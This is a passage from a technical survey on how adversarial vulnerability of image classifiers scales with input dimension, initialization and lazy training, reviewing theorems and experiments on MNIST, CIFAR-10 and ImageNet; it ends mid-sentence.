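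The theorem holds the total change fixed and is weak when U is large, as it is for real images, which are far from evenly spread because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. For images enlarged by copying pixels, Shafahi and colleagues prove that size makes no fundamental difference to vulnerability. If every classifier for the original images is vulnerable to perturbations of length ε with probability at least p, then every classifier for images enlarged b times in each direction is vulnerable to perturbations of length bε with probability at least p, and the converse also holds. The proof averages the pixels in each copied block, which reduces a perturbation of length bε to one of length at most ε. Enlarging the images therefore doesn't help an attacker who makes the same size of change per pixel against a classifier that averages first.

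They then trained networks on MNIST digits of 28, 56 and 112 pixels a side and plotted the success of PGD attacks against the ℓ2 length of the perturbation. After ordinary training, the networks for larger digits were far more vulnerable to perturbations of the same length. The random-weight theory predicts that fooling an untrained network takes the same length at every image size. The tolerated change per pixel would then shrink as 1/√d, but in the trained networks it must have shrunk faster.

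The architecture may have contributed to this. Shafahi and colleagues changed only the fully connected layer to fit the larger images, so each convolutional kernel covered a smaller part of the digit. The CIFAR-10 experiment avoided this by using dilated kernels.

After training on attacked images, the tolerated ℓ2 length doubled each time the side length doubled. The tolerated change per pixel therefore stayed constant, as in the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks. The two groups measured perturbations differently, but their findings agree once converted to the same units. Both found that vulnerability grew with image size after ordinary training, but not after sufficiently strong training against attacks. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the growth after ordinary training to the weakness of the training process.

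Shafahi and colleagues also compared MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, which have 3,136 coordinates, with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. Both datasets have ten classes, and because d is almost equal, total and per-pixel budgets give the same ranking. The CIFAR-10 networks were much more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 images, which corresponds to a smaller U, and conclude that complexity matters more than dimension.

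That seems to explain why CIFAR-10 is harder to defend than MNIST. But a large difference between two datasets at the same d doesn't show what happens to one dataset as d increases. Their own results on enlarged digits show that both factors matter after ordinary training.

### Do sharper photographs spread out more?

The spread of the data could cause vulnerability to grow with resolution only if the images of a class filled more of the cube at higher resolutions. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this with photographs of vegetable seeds and food, and pictures from ten image generators.

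For each class, they computed the volume V of a box that contains all the class's images, with sides along the main directions in which those images vary. They report −ln(V)/d, which would stay constant if the volume shrank exponentially with d. This value rose with image size in all three datasets, so the volume shrank at least exponentially. For the seed photographs, it averaged 0.80 at 32 pixels a side and 2.91 at 96. The exact values are uncertain because the researchers needed more images for the calculation and created most of them by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering the originals.

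With volumes this small, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues becomes useless. At a value of 0.80, it guarantees adversarial examples only for perturbations that change a typical pixel by about half its full range. Attacks in the 2026 experiments mostly needed changes of between 0.1% and 1%.

This removes one argument that the data causes the vulnerability, but the data could still be a cause. Small class volumes are necessary for robust classification but not sufficient, because the classes might still lie very close together. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the vulnerability they measured comes from the data's geometry or from the networks.

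### Concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (first titled *Adversarial Spheres*), studied a classification task simple enough to analyze exactly. Each input lies on one of two spheres around the origin, with radius 1 or 1.3, and the network has to tell which. They measured the ℓ2 distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest misclassified point on the same sphere. Since the radius is the same for every input dimension d, a fixed distance is also a fixed fraction of the input's ℓ2 norm. If the inputs are rescaled so that each coordinate has variance one, that distance corresponds to a fixed change per coordinate.

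They prove that if a classifier gets a share p of the inner sphere right, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(p) / √d,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. It is 2.3 for 99% accuracy and 5.2 for one error in ten million. Reducing errors by a factor of 100,000 therefore little more than doubles the possible distance. The reason is geometric. Almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, so even a tiny region of errors around one pole extends close to most points.

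At d = 500, a ReLU network with two hidden layers made no mistakes on 20 million random inputs. An attack that stayed on the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. At d = 100, the average distance to an error was about 0.7. The distance therefore fell by a factor of almost four from d = 100 to d = 500, while 1/√d scaling would give a factor of 2.2. However, the two networks probably also had different error rates. Below d = 100, the attack found no errors.

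These errors are points that the data can contain, unlike images whose pixels differ within a copied block. So on the spheres, the shape of the data does make robustness harder as d grows. Adversarial examples can still be avoided there in high dimension. With unlimited training data at d = 500, a network whose hidden units square their inputs learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples on the spheres.

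Gilmer and colleagues also checked whether a similar bound could explain the vulnerability of image classifiers, and found evidence against it. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of MNIST digits and lies at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away on average, so the geometry of the digits would allow errors about five times as far away at a similar error rate. Unlike the spheres, which vary equally in all directions, MNIST digits vary strongly in a few directions and hardly at all in most others.

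### Distances on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The relative perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured on different datasets are a rough check of the 1/√d rate. Each is the perturbation's norm divided by the image's norm, so comparing them across datasets is like comparing changes per pixel.

| Dataset and network | Error on clean images | Relative perturbation | Multiple of 1/√d |
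|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 1% | 0.20 | 5.6 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.7% | 0.11 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 11.5% | 0.023 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 22.6% | 0.030 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet, CaffeNet | 42.6% | 0.0027 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet, GoogLeNet | 31.3% | 0.0019 | 0.7 |

The last column falls about fivefold from MNIST to ImageNet. It would be constant if the distances followed 1/√d exactly, so the measured distances shrink faster than the theory predicts.

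The number of classes accounts for some of the difference, because the two highest logits tend to be closer together when there are more classes. In a wide random network, whose logits are nearly independent, the typical distance from an input to a decision boundary is about 0.4‖x‖₂/√d with ten classes and 0.2‖x‖₂/√d with a thousand. In the trained CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, this distance is 3 to 5 times as large as in a random network with the same number of classes. In the trained MNIST networks, it is 8 to 15 times as large.

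After this correction, the step from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet fits the √d rate well, but the fit is weak evidence. The datasets differ, as do the networks' designs and their error rates, which range from 1% to 43%. Any of these differences could move the boundary closer to the images. The comparison also cannot show whether the networks kept a property from initialization or acquired it in training. The contrast between enlarged MNIST and CIFAR-10 shows how much can change at a constant d, so only experiments that vary the size of the same images can isolate the effect of d.

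### Recent measurements at several resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran such an experiment on a larger scale in 2026. They shrank the images in their three datasets to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side and trained 192 networks, each at one resolution. The networks came from four families, each with ordinary training and three kinds of defence. For every network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

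Attacks became easier as resolution increased, including targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses which wrong class the network outputs. The table gives results for some of the networks trained on seed photographs, converted to root-mean-square changes in steps of an 8-bit image. CLIP is an image encoder trained on pairs of images and text. The researchers left it unchanged and combined it with a small trained classifier.

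| Network | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels | Reduction from 64 to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 3.97 | 2.55 | 2.19 | 1.68 | 2.4 times |
| EfficientNet, adversarial training | 6.59 | 2.10 | 1.75 | 1.19 | 5.5 times |
| CLIP, ordinary training | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 3.2 times |
| CLIP, adversarial training | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 2.4 times |

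As images grow from 64 to 400 pixels per side, √d grows by a factor of 6.25. All four reductions are smaller than this, and three are less than 3.5. Vulnerability therefore grew with resolution in these networks, but more slowly than √d. Sharper images contain more information, which may have offset some of the growth.

Adversarial training did not remove the dependence here, although it did on the enlarged CIFAR-10 images and digits. The difference may come from how the training attacks were limited. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues stopped each attack as soon as it fooled the network, so if larger images needed less change per pixel, the networks for those images trained on weaker attacks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues instead compared image sizes at the same attack budget per pixel during training. The type of image may also matter, because real photographs, unlike enlarged images, lose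 information when shrunk.

CLIP becomes more vulnerable as image resolution increases, but a larger input layer cannot be the cause. CLIP resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so its encoder has 150,528 inputs at every resolution in the table. The cause might be the finer detail in sharper images or the finer control that an attacker has over them. These factors presumably affect the other networks too, so the experiment does not measure the effect of the networks' input dimension alone.

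Evidence on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, is more limited. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment that used PGD to attack several open models, including LLaVA. Neither image encoders with higher input resolution nor larger language models improved robustness. This result is equally compatible with vulnerability growing with resolution and with it staying the same.

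## Training on low-dimensional data, and training that barely moves the weights

The experiments on enlarged images show that vulnerability can still grow with input dimension after training, but not whether trained networks inherit this growth from their random initial weights. Researchers have proved that trained networks inherit vulnerability in two settings. In the first, the training data lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and part of each first-layer weight vector never changes. In the second, called lazy training, every weight vector moves only slightly, and the whole input gradient stays close to its initial value.

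### Weights that training cannot reach

A neuron in the first layer with weight vector w affects the loss only through the dot product w·x. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to w is some number times x, so each step of gradient descent adds a weighted sum of training inputs to w. If all the training inputs lie in a linear subspace, so does every update, and the part of w at right angles to the subspace keeps its random initial value throughout training.

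This untouched part has no effect on the output for any input in the subspace, because its product with such an input is zero. Accuracy on clean training or test data therefore doesn't depend on it. But it is still part of the input gradient, and an attacker can move an input out of the subspace.

A linear model f(x) = w·x shows how large the effect is. Suppose that d = 3,072, the inputs have length √d ≈ 55 and lie in a 100-dimensional subspace, and the initial weights have the LeCun variance 1/d. Training doesn't change the part of w in the other 2,972 dimensions, which has a length of about √(2,972/3,072) ≈ 0.98. If the trained model's output for an image is 1, moving the image by 1/0.98 ≈ 1.02 in the opposite direction to this part reduces the output to 0. This distance is 1.8% of the image's length. An ℓ∞ attack needs about 0.023 standard deviations per coordinate if this part of w is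 spread evenly over the pixels.

Halving the initial weights halves the untouched part and doubles the distance to about 2.03, provided that training still brings the output to 1.

If d grows while the data remain 100-dimensional, the length of the untouched part approaches 1. The distance for an output of 1 then stays close to 1, while the length of the image grows as √d. The change needed per pixel shrinks as 1/√d, as in an untrained network.

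### The theorem for ReLU networks

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves a version of this result for networks with one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons. The first-layer weights start with variance 1/d and are trained by gradient descent on the two-class cross-entropy loss. The output weights are randomly set to +1/√m or −1/√m and stay fixed. The data must lie in a subspace of dimension r but can otherwise be arbitrary.

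Their Theorem 4.1 concerns the gradient of the trained network's output at any input in the subspace. With probability at least 1 − e^(−(d−r)/16), the part of this gradient at right angles to the subspace has a length of at least

√( (k/2m) · (d − r)/d ),

where k is the number of hidden neurons that are active at that input.

The proof uses the fact that whether a neuron is active at a point in the subspace depends only on the part of its weights inside the subspace, both before and after training. The perpendicular parts of the weights, which training does not change, are independent of which neurons are active. The perpendicular part of the gradient is therefore a sum of k independent random vectors, one for each active neuron, and its typical length is √((k/m) · (d − r)/d). With half the neurons active and the dimensions of the linear example, this length is 0.70, compared with 0.71 for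 the whole gradient before training. Training therefore cannot make the gradient much shorter at these inputs unless it switches off many neurons.

Training can still increase the distance to a sign change by making the output larger. At an output of 10, the first-order distance along the untouched directions is about 14, a quarter of the input's length. But the cross-entropy loss then does little to increase the output further, because its derivative with respect to a correct output of 10 is only about 0.00005. Melamed and colleagues argue that after any realistic amount of training, the smallest output on the training data grows no faster than a power of log d as d increases. For large d, the corresponding distance is much smaller than the input's length of √d.

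A large gradient alone does not prove that a flip exists, so their Theorem 5.1 constructs one. It uses a single direction for all inputs: the sum of the untouched weight parts, each with the sign opposite to that of its neuron's output weight. The direction resembles the one that Bubeck and colleagues found for untrained networks. Moving a positively classified input this way raises the sums entering neurons with negative output weights and lowers those entering neurons with positive ones. A perturbation of length at most

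8√2 · |f(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/(d − r))

flips the sign, where k′ is the number of active neurons whose output weights oppose the current sign.

For this to work, each neuron's own contribution to the direction must outweigh the random contributions of the other m − 1 neurons. The theorem therefore requires d − r to be at least 32(m − 1) ln(m²d), which allows at most eight hidden neurons when there are 2,972 untouched dimensions. The constant is also loose. If a quarter of the neurons count towards k′, the bound for an output of 1 is 46, while the linear approximation gives about 2 in the same direction. Melamed and colleagues describe the width condition, which the gradient theorem does not have, as a limitation of their proof technique.

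### Smaller initial weights and a weight penalty

Rescaling an untrained ReLU network does not change its decisions, but shrinking the initial weights can make the trained network more robust. This is because training restores the scale of the weights inside the data subspace but does not change the parts outside it, which stay small.

If the first-layer weights start with standard deviation β, the perpendicular part of the gradient has length at most β√(2k(d − r)/m), with the same probability as before. Setting β to 1/(d√2) brings this bound below 1/√d. At d = 3,072, the initial weights are then 78 times smaller than LeCun weights. In the linear example, an attacker who uses only the untouched directions would have to move an image by about 80, more than the image's own length, to cancel an output of 1.

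The second remedy is to add ½λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Each training step of size η then multiplies the parts of the weights that the data leave untouched by 1 − ηλ. After T steps, these parts have shrunk by a factor of (1 − ηλ)^T, as if the network had started with smaller weights. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, halving them takes about 14,000 steps, and shrinking them 78-fold takes about 87,000.

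These results bound the gradient only in directions perpendicular to the data subspace. They do not rule out a short perturbation within the subspace that changes the predicted label, and they do not give a minimum distance to a label change in any direction.

Melamed and colleagues also tested the first remedy in three-layer networks, on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions and on points from a sphere occupying 28 of 784 dimensions. They divided the first layer's usual initial weights by various factors and attacked 200 points after training. Smaller initial weights increased the distance to the decision boundary for unrestricted attacks and for attacks at right angles to the data subspace, but made almost no difference for attacks within it, as one would expect if the gain comes from the untouched weights. In smaller experiments with two or three input dimensions, both remedies moved the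 boundary away from the data even when the researchers trained all the layers.

### Copied pixels and shared weights

Images enlarged by copying pixels satisfy the subspace assumption exactly. A CIFAR-10 image enlarged to 256 pixels a side has 196,608 coordinates but lies in a subspace of at most 3,072 dimensions, because all 64 pixels in each block have the same color. Differences between pixels in the same block are orthogonal to this subspace, so training a fully connected network leaves the first-layer weights along these directions at their random initial values.

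If every pixel becomes a b by b block, the part of a LeCun-initialized weight vector that training leaves unchanged has a length of about √(1 − 1/b²), which is 0.87 for b = 2 and 0.99 for b = 8. The ℓ1 norm of this part grows roughly as √d. So for this kind of network and data, ordinary training cannot remove the growth with input dimension by changing these weights. The same holds for deeper fully connected networks, because the updates to their first layer are also combinations of inputs.

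It even holds for Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales each weight's update separately. This rescaling can move weights out of the subspace of the data. With copied pixels, however, all the weights in a block receive the same sequence of derivatives, so Adam changes them equally and their differences persist.

The convolutional networks that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained on enlarged images do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. A convolutional kernel receives updates from patches at every position, so it has an untouched part only if all the patches lie in a common subspace. They need not, even if the images form a low-dimensional set. If each pixel becomes a 2 by 2 block, for example, a three-pixel row of a patch has the form (a, a, b) or (a, b, b), depending on its position. Rows of these two forms together span all three dimensions, and so do columns. Training can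 therefore change all 27 weights of a 3 by 3 colour kernel. The dilated kernels in the CIFAR-10 experiment skipped the copies and covered much the same patches as in the original images, so they had no obvious untouched part either.

The √d growth in those networks must therefore have another cause, perhaps the way the shared kernels combine across positions and layers. Melamed and colleagues leave convolutional networks as an open problem. Their argument applies more easily to a vision transformer that cuts an image into separate patches and applies the same linear map to each. If the patch edges line up with the copied blocks, no patch varies within a block, so the part of the map that acts on such variation gets no updates from the data.

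### Curved data sets and real images

Real images lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, but not exactly in it. Melamed and colleagues found that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10 and 216 account for 95%. For MNIST, the numbers are 86 and 153. The variance in the remaining directions is small but not zero, so training can change the weights in those directions.

Data can also be low-dimensional without lying in a small subspace. A curve is one-dimensional, but it can bend through every dimension of the space around it. Researchers call the number of directions in which the data vary locally the intrinsic dimension, and the number of input coordinates the ambient dimension. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, estimated the intrinsic dimension with three methods:

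| Images | Input dimension | Local principal components | Maximum likelihood | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 38 | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 9 | 28 | 32 |
| ImageNet dogs and churches, 64 pixels a side | 12,288 | 12 | 21 | 29 |
| The same, 128 pixels | 49,152 | 12 | 22 | 30 |
| The same, 320 pixels | 307,200 | 12 | 23 | 31 |

The methods' estimates differ by a factor of up to about three, but all are far below the input dimension. For the ImageNet photographs, the estimates hardly change as the number of coordinates increases 25-fold.

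Haldar and colleagues also prove a theorem for two-layer ReLU networks after unlimited training on clean data that do not share one subspace. The data form K clusters, each with a single label. Every cluster varies in the same s directions, apart from a little noise, but has its own random shift into the surrounding space. If the shifts stay comparable in length to the rest of the signal and the classes are balanced, a perturbation of ℓ2 length of order √(s/K) outside the s shared directions flips the output. Its largest change to any coordinate shrinks as √(log d / d), close to the 1/√d rate of random networks.

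Here, however, the vulnerability comes from training and does not depend on the initial weights. Because the shifts distinguish the clusters, they help predict the labels, and the network learns weights in those directions. In simulations with s = 100, reducing the initial weights to 1% of their usual size, or adding a strong weight penalty, improved robustness only slightly. Both remedies work on weights that the data do not affect, but here the data affect the weights in the directions of the shifts.

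Haldar and colleagues argue that the effect in the subspace theorem would disappear if training ran to convergence. On data that the network can separate, the weights inside the subspace grow without limit, so the parts outside it, which training leaves unchanged, eventually become negligible. The argument is correct but matters little in practice, because training is too slow to reach that point. In a linear model trained with a fixed step size, the output grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, so raising the output from 10 to 20 would take about 22,000 times as many steps.

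Their experiments on real images are consistent with a growing gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension. They added grey borders to MNIST digits, which add pixels but no information, and trained a convolutional network at each image size. As the borders widened, the ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool the network shrank and then levelled off. They also trained 18-layer residual networks to tell dogs from churches at the three resolutions in the table. All reached about 99% accuracy, but the networks trained on larger images were more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks.

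The standard form of this residual network ends with global average pooling, which prevents such growth at initialization in the networks that the 2019 theorem covers. The growth may therefore have arisen during training. The comparison is not enough to tell, because these networks also use batch normalization and residual connections, and the larger photographs contain more detail.

### Directions in which the data barely vary

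On real images, a more accurate description than "never changes" is "changes slowly". Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, study data with standard deviation σ₁ in some directions and a smaller standard deviation σ₂ in the rest. For logistic regression and two-layer networks without ReLUs, they show that the number of training steps needed to learn the weights in the low-variance directions grows as

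(σ₁/σ₂)².

The step size causes this delay. It has to be small enough to keep training stable in the high-variance directions, where the loss curves most steeply. A step that small makes very slow progress in the low-variance directions, where the loss is much flatter. If the spread is 100 times smaller there, learning takes about 10,000 times as many steps. In the limit σ₂ = 0, the weights never converge, which agrees with the subspace theorem.

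Slow learning does the most harm when the high-variance directions cannot separate the classes. The paper gives the example of telling birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and is enough to classify most animals, but a large insect can have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak settles the remaining cases but varies much less. A classifier quickly reaches a low loss using wing length and learns the proper weight for the beak much later. Until then, its decision boundary can lie very close to some animals.

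The paper's image experiments provide weaker support for this explanation. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the researchers continued ordinary training for 1,000 to 4,000 epochs, long after clean accuracy had levelled off, and accuracy under PGD attack kept rising. On CIFAR-10 it reached about 60% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, above the 47% that the paper cites for a network trained on PGD attacks. Such a result from training on clean images alone calls for caution. The training loss was close to zero after about ten epochs, so gradient masking may have weakened the attack. Testing with AutoAttack would better show how much of the gain is real.

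The theory does offer a convincing reason why training on attacked images works. The attacks move images in all d dimensions, so the training set no longer lacks any direction. In the linear model, one can follow the effect on the untouched part of w. The best ℓ2 attack of size ε moves each input by ε against its correct label, along w/‖w‖. A training step of size η on the attacked input then multiplies the untouched part by

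1 − ηε|L′| / ‖w‖,

where L′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. Training on attacks thus shrinks the part of w that clean training leaves alone, much as a weight penalty does. This is consistent with the disappearance of the √d growth in PGD-trained networks on enlarged images.

### When every weight vector stays near its starting point

The second setting makes no assumption about the dimension of the data. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, consider two-layer ReLU networks of width m with fixed output weights of ±1/√m. They scale the inputs to length one and draw the first-layer weights with variance one, so that each initial weight vector has a length of about √d. Training is lazy, in their definition, if no weight vector moves further than

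C₀/√m

from its starting point, for some constant C₀. With C₀ = 10 and d = 784, each vector may move by 1.1% of its length at width 1,000 and by 0.11% at width 100,000.

Such small movements can still change the classifier. Moving one active neuron's weights by C₀/√m changes the output by at most C₀/m. About m/2 neurons are active, so together they can change the output by about C₀/2. This is enough to fit many data sets, since the initial output is typically around 0.7.

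Training changes the gradient much less, relative to its initial size. The gradient's initial length is about √(d/2), or 39 at d = 3,072, and moving the active weight vectors can change it by at most about C₀/2. Neurons that switch on or off also change the gradient, but their share is at most of order 1/√m, so their effect fades in wide networks. The output therefore grows by a constant while the gradient remains of order √d, and the first-order distance is still of order 1/√d.

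Theorem 3.1 of the paper proves that, for any fixed input, a single step along the gradient, of length at most a constant times 1/√d, flips the output's sign with high probability over the initial weights. This holds simultaneously for every network whose weight vectors stay within the allowed distance of their initial values. The result therefore doesn't depend on the training algorithm or the labels, and even training on attacked inputs cannot produce a robust network without leaving the lazy regime. A corollary shows that, for any distribution of inputs of length one, an attack of this size, up to logarithmic factors, succeeds on at least 90% of inputs.

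The width must satisfy

d^2.4 ≤ m ≤ C₄ · exp(d^0.24),

and must also exceed a constant that depends on the permitted probability of failure. The proof builds on the single-step argument of Bubeck and colleagues and has the same practical limitation. If C₄ is one, the conditions at d = 3,072 require at least 234 million neurons and at most about 960. No width satisfies both until d reaches about three million.

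### Lazy networks on handwritten digits

Wang and colleagues tested the predicted rate at ordinary sizes. They trained networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with the images resized to between 5 and 28 pixels a side, and stopped training if any weight vector left the allowed region. All the networks had test errors below 1%. The gradient grew as √d, and the step needed to flip a prediction shrank as 1/√d relative to the input. This step was larger for larger values of C₀.

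The researchers then trained on PGD attacks while forcing the weights to stay in the region. At width 1,000 with C₀ = 10, accuracy under attack fell sharply to zero once the perturbation exceeded about 5/√d, which is 0.18 for the full-size digits. Dividing an output change of C₀/2 = 5 by a gradient of √(d/2) gives a similar first-order estimate of about 7/√d.

Allowing the weights to move further removed the vulnerability. For full-size digits and a perturbation of 0.2, networks became completely robust to PGD once the weight vectors could move slightly more than 25/√m. At width m = 1,000, this is 2.8% of their initial length, so a small change in the weights can be enough to make a network robust on this easy task.

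Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, reach a related conclusion for networks that learn a quadratic function from unlimited data. They approximate lazy training by the initial network plus a term that is linear in the weight changes. Their Theorem 6.2 states that the initial network adds its own average squared gradient to that of the trained model without affecting the test error. This is hard to reconcile with their setup, because the trainable term can reproduce the initial function exactly, so a fully optimized model would cancel that function and its extra gradient. In the subspace setting, by contrast, clean data contain no information that training could use to cancel the untouched weights.

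### How far practical networks are from lazy training

Practical image classifiers are far from meeting the conditions of the lazy-training theorem. At d = 3,072, a first layer of the minimum width the theorem requires would contain about 700 billion weights. Most image classifiers also have many layers, convolutions and normalization, and their training changes the output weights, which the theorem holds fixed.

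The success of PGD training suggests that the difference does not come only from proof technique. If practical networks stayed in a regime like the one Wang and colleagues describe, no training method could make them robust to perturbations of order 1/√d. PGD-trained networks on enlarged CIFAR-10 images no longer showed the √d growth, so their weights must have moved further than an analogous theorem would allow. This does not show how far ordinary training moves the weights.

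Whether training is lazy depends on the scale of the initial weights as well as the network's width. *Demystifying Lazy Training of Neural Networks from a Macroscopic Viewpoint* (2024) cites work by Chizat and colleagues that treats this scale as the main factor. With larger initial weights, a smaller relative change in the weights alters the output by a given amount, so even a network of moderate width can train lazily. The paper also cites evidence that larger initial weights can make a network less accurate on new data, which is a reason to avoid this regime in practice.

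## Smaller initial weights, and vulnerability that training itself creates

Large initial weights tend to keep training lazy, and lazy training leaves a network vulnerable, so an obvious remedy is to start from smaller weights. This doesn't change the decisions of an untrained ReLU network without biases, but it can make a trained network more robust if the data lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Whether it helps more generally depends on whether a trained network's vulnerability is left over from initialization or arises during training.

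### A bound that rises with the initial weights

Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, derive a bound that connects the two. They mainly study graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph from each node's features and those of its neighbours, but their Theorem 6 covers ordinary networks too. After t epochs of gradient descent, an ℓ2 perturbation of length ε changes the output of an L-layer network by at most

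ε · Π_l (2^t ‖W_l(0)‖ + 2^(t+1) ‖W_l\*‖),

where the product runs over the L layers. W_l(0) is the initial weight matrix of layer l, W_l\* is the matrix that training converges to, and ‖·‖ is the largest singular value.

The proof first bounds the change in the output. A layer can lengthen a perturbation by at most a factor of ‖W_l‖, and ReLU never lengthens it, so the output changes by at most ε times the product of the layers' norms. The proof then bounds those norms. If the loss is smooth and the learning rate is small enough, the norm of a weight matrix after one training step is at most twice its previous value plus ‖W_l\*‖. Applying this bound t times gives the powers of two.

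The bound rises with the size of the initial weights and the number of epochs. Ennadir and colleagues conclude that larger initial weights and more epochs make a network more vulnerable. For attacks that add or remove edges of a graph, the product over layers enters the bound twice, so the bound depends more strongly on the initial weights.

An upper bound on the change in the output can certify that no permitted attack changes the class, if the bound is smaller than the suitably scaled gap between the two highest logits. But it cannot show that one network is more vulnerable than another, because the true change may lie far below both networks' bounds. Here it must lie far below them, because the graph experiments used 300 epochs, for which 2^t is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and that factor appears once per layer. The bounds grow with t only because the proof allows every step to double the weights.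 Ennadir and colleagues note that (1 + ηs)^t can replace 2^t, where η is the learning rate and s measures the smoothness of the loss. This factor is roughly linear in t only while tηs is well below one.

The bound also treats W_l\* as given, although it can depend on the initial weights. And the bound limits the change in the output without comparing that change to the size of the output, so it has the same defect as the raw gradient.

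Under the stronger assumption that the loss is strongly convex in the weights, the factor in front of ‖W_l(0)‖ shrinks exponentially with t instead of growing. But a strongly convex loss has a single minimum, so training would end at the same network from every initialization. Networks with hidden layers do not normally meet this assumption, since swapping two hidden neurons gives different weights with the same loss.

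### What the experiments add

The experiments are better evidence than the bound. Ennadir and colleagues trained two-layer graph networks on Cora and CiteSeer, two collections of scientific papers linked by citations, and gave attackers a budget of edge changes equal to 10% to 40% of the graph's edge count. Larger variance in the initial weights led to a larger loss of accuracy under attack. At the two largest budgets, the difference between initializations was 5 to 15 percentage points. Scaling up uniform or orthogonal initial weights had a similar effect.

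Accuracy under attack also rose at first during training and then fell, while clean accuracy levelled off. This agrees with Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' finding that early stopping helped on enlarged CIFAR-10 images.

For an ordinary network on MNIST, they compared orthogonal, uniform, He and Xavier initialization, which sets the variance from the number of outputs as well as inputs. Clean accuracy was similar for all four. Under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.1, the best and worst differed by around 60 percentage points, although the paper's abstract gives the largest gap as 50%. The four schemes differ in more than scale, so scale may not explain the whole gap.

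The MNIST result is consistent with the idea that weights training barely changes contribute to vulnerability. Pixels near the edge of the image are black in almost every digit, so training hardly changes the first-layer weights attached to them. Smaller initial values therefore make the network less sensitive to an attacker's changes to those pixels. This benefit should be smaller on data that vary substantially in every direction.

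### Starting too small for lazy training

Zhu and colleagues, whose bounds on depth assume lazy training, also ask when a network must leave that regime. In their Theorem 2, the network has width m and L layers whose initial weights have standard deviations β₁, …, β_L, and its output is divided by a constant α. If

α ≫ (m^(3/2) · (β₁ + … + β_L))^L

and the width is much larger than the input dimension, then at some point in training every layer has moved much further than the length of its initial weight matrix. The theorem assumes that at least one label is bounded away from zero and that training fits the data well. With α = 1, a standard deviation of 1/m² satisfies the condition if m is much larger than L². He and LeCun initialization do not satisfy it.

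This is because a network with tiny weights outputs almost zero, so its weights must grow greatly before it can reproduce a label of ordinary size. For example, suppose a two-layer network has 784 inputs, 1,024 hidden neurons and weights of standard deviation 1/1,024². For an input of length one, its output cannot exceed the product of the lengths of the two weight matrices, which is about 0.00000003. This product must grow about 40-million-fold before the network can output 1. The initial weights then make up almost none of the final weights, except in directions that training cannot change.

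Theorem 3 bounds the sensitivity of such a network early in training. It covers two-layer networks trained with the squared loss on n examples, with initial weights of standard deviation about m^(−c), where c is at least 1.5 and m is much larger than n². The measure is again P, the average change in the output after a random step of length ε, except that it no longer averages over the initial weights. Up to constants, P/ε is at most

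(√(n log m) + n) / m^(c−1) · (1/√(n³m) + 1/m^(c−0.5)).

This falls as the network gets wider, and falls faster for smaller initial weights. For c = 2, it falls as m^(−1.5). The paper's remark gives m^(−2.5), but the remark omits the larger of the two terms in the last bracket.

But the theorem holds only for a limited training time, and its bound implies that the network has not yet learned much. In wide networks, gradients this small leave the outputs too small to match labels of fixed size, as with the LeCun bound for very deep networks. The small value of P is therefore little guide to how far an input must move to change the decision.

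Zhu and colleagues also trained two-layer networks on MNIST from weights of standard deviation 1/m² and compared them with He-initialized ones. The He networks' weights moved little relative to their initial size, and less in wider networks. In the networks with smaller initial weights, the relative movement kept growing during training. P was clearly lower in these networks and fell steadily with width, whereas in the He networks it rose before falling.

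Some of this difference may be real. A random step moves the input in all 784 directions, including those in which digits barely vary, where the He networks keep more of their random initial weights. Some of the difference may also come from smaller logits, as with the deep LeCun networks.

### A robust network that training does not find

Even if training erased every trace of the initial weights, the result could still be fragile. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove this for two-layer ReLU networks with biases, trained on n examples from two classes. All inputs have length √d, and the inputs must be nearly orthogonal to one another. If p is the largest absolute dot product between two of them, the theorem requires

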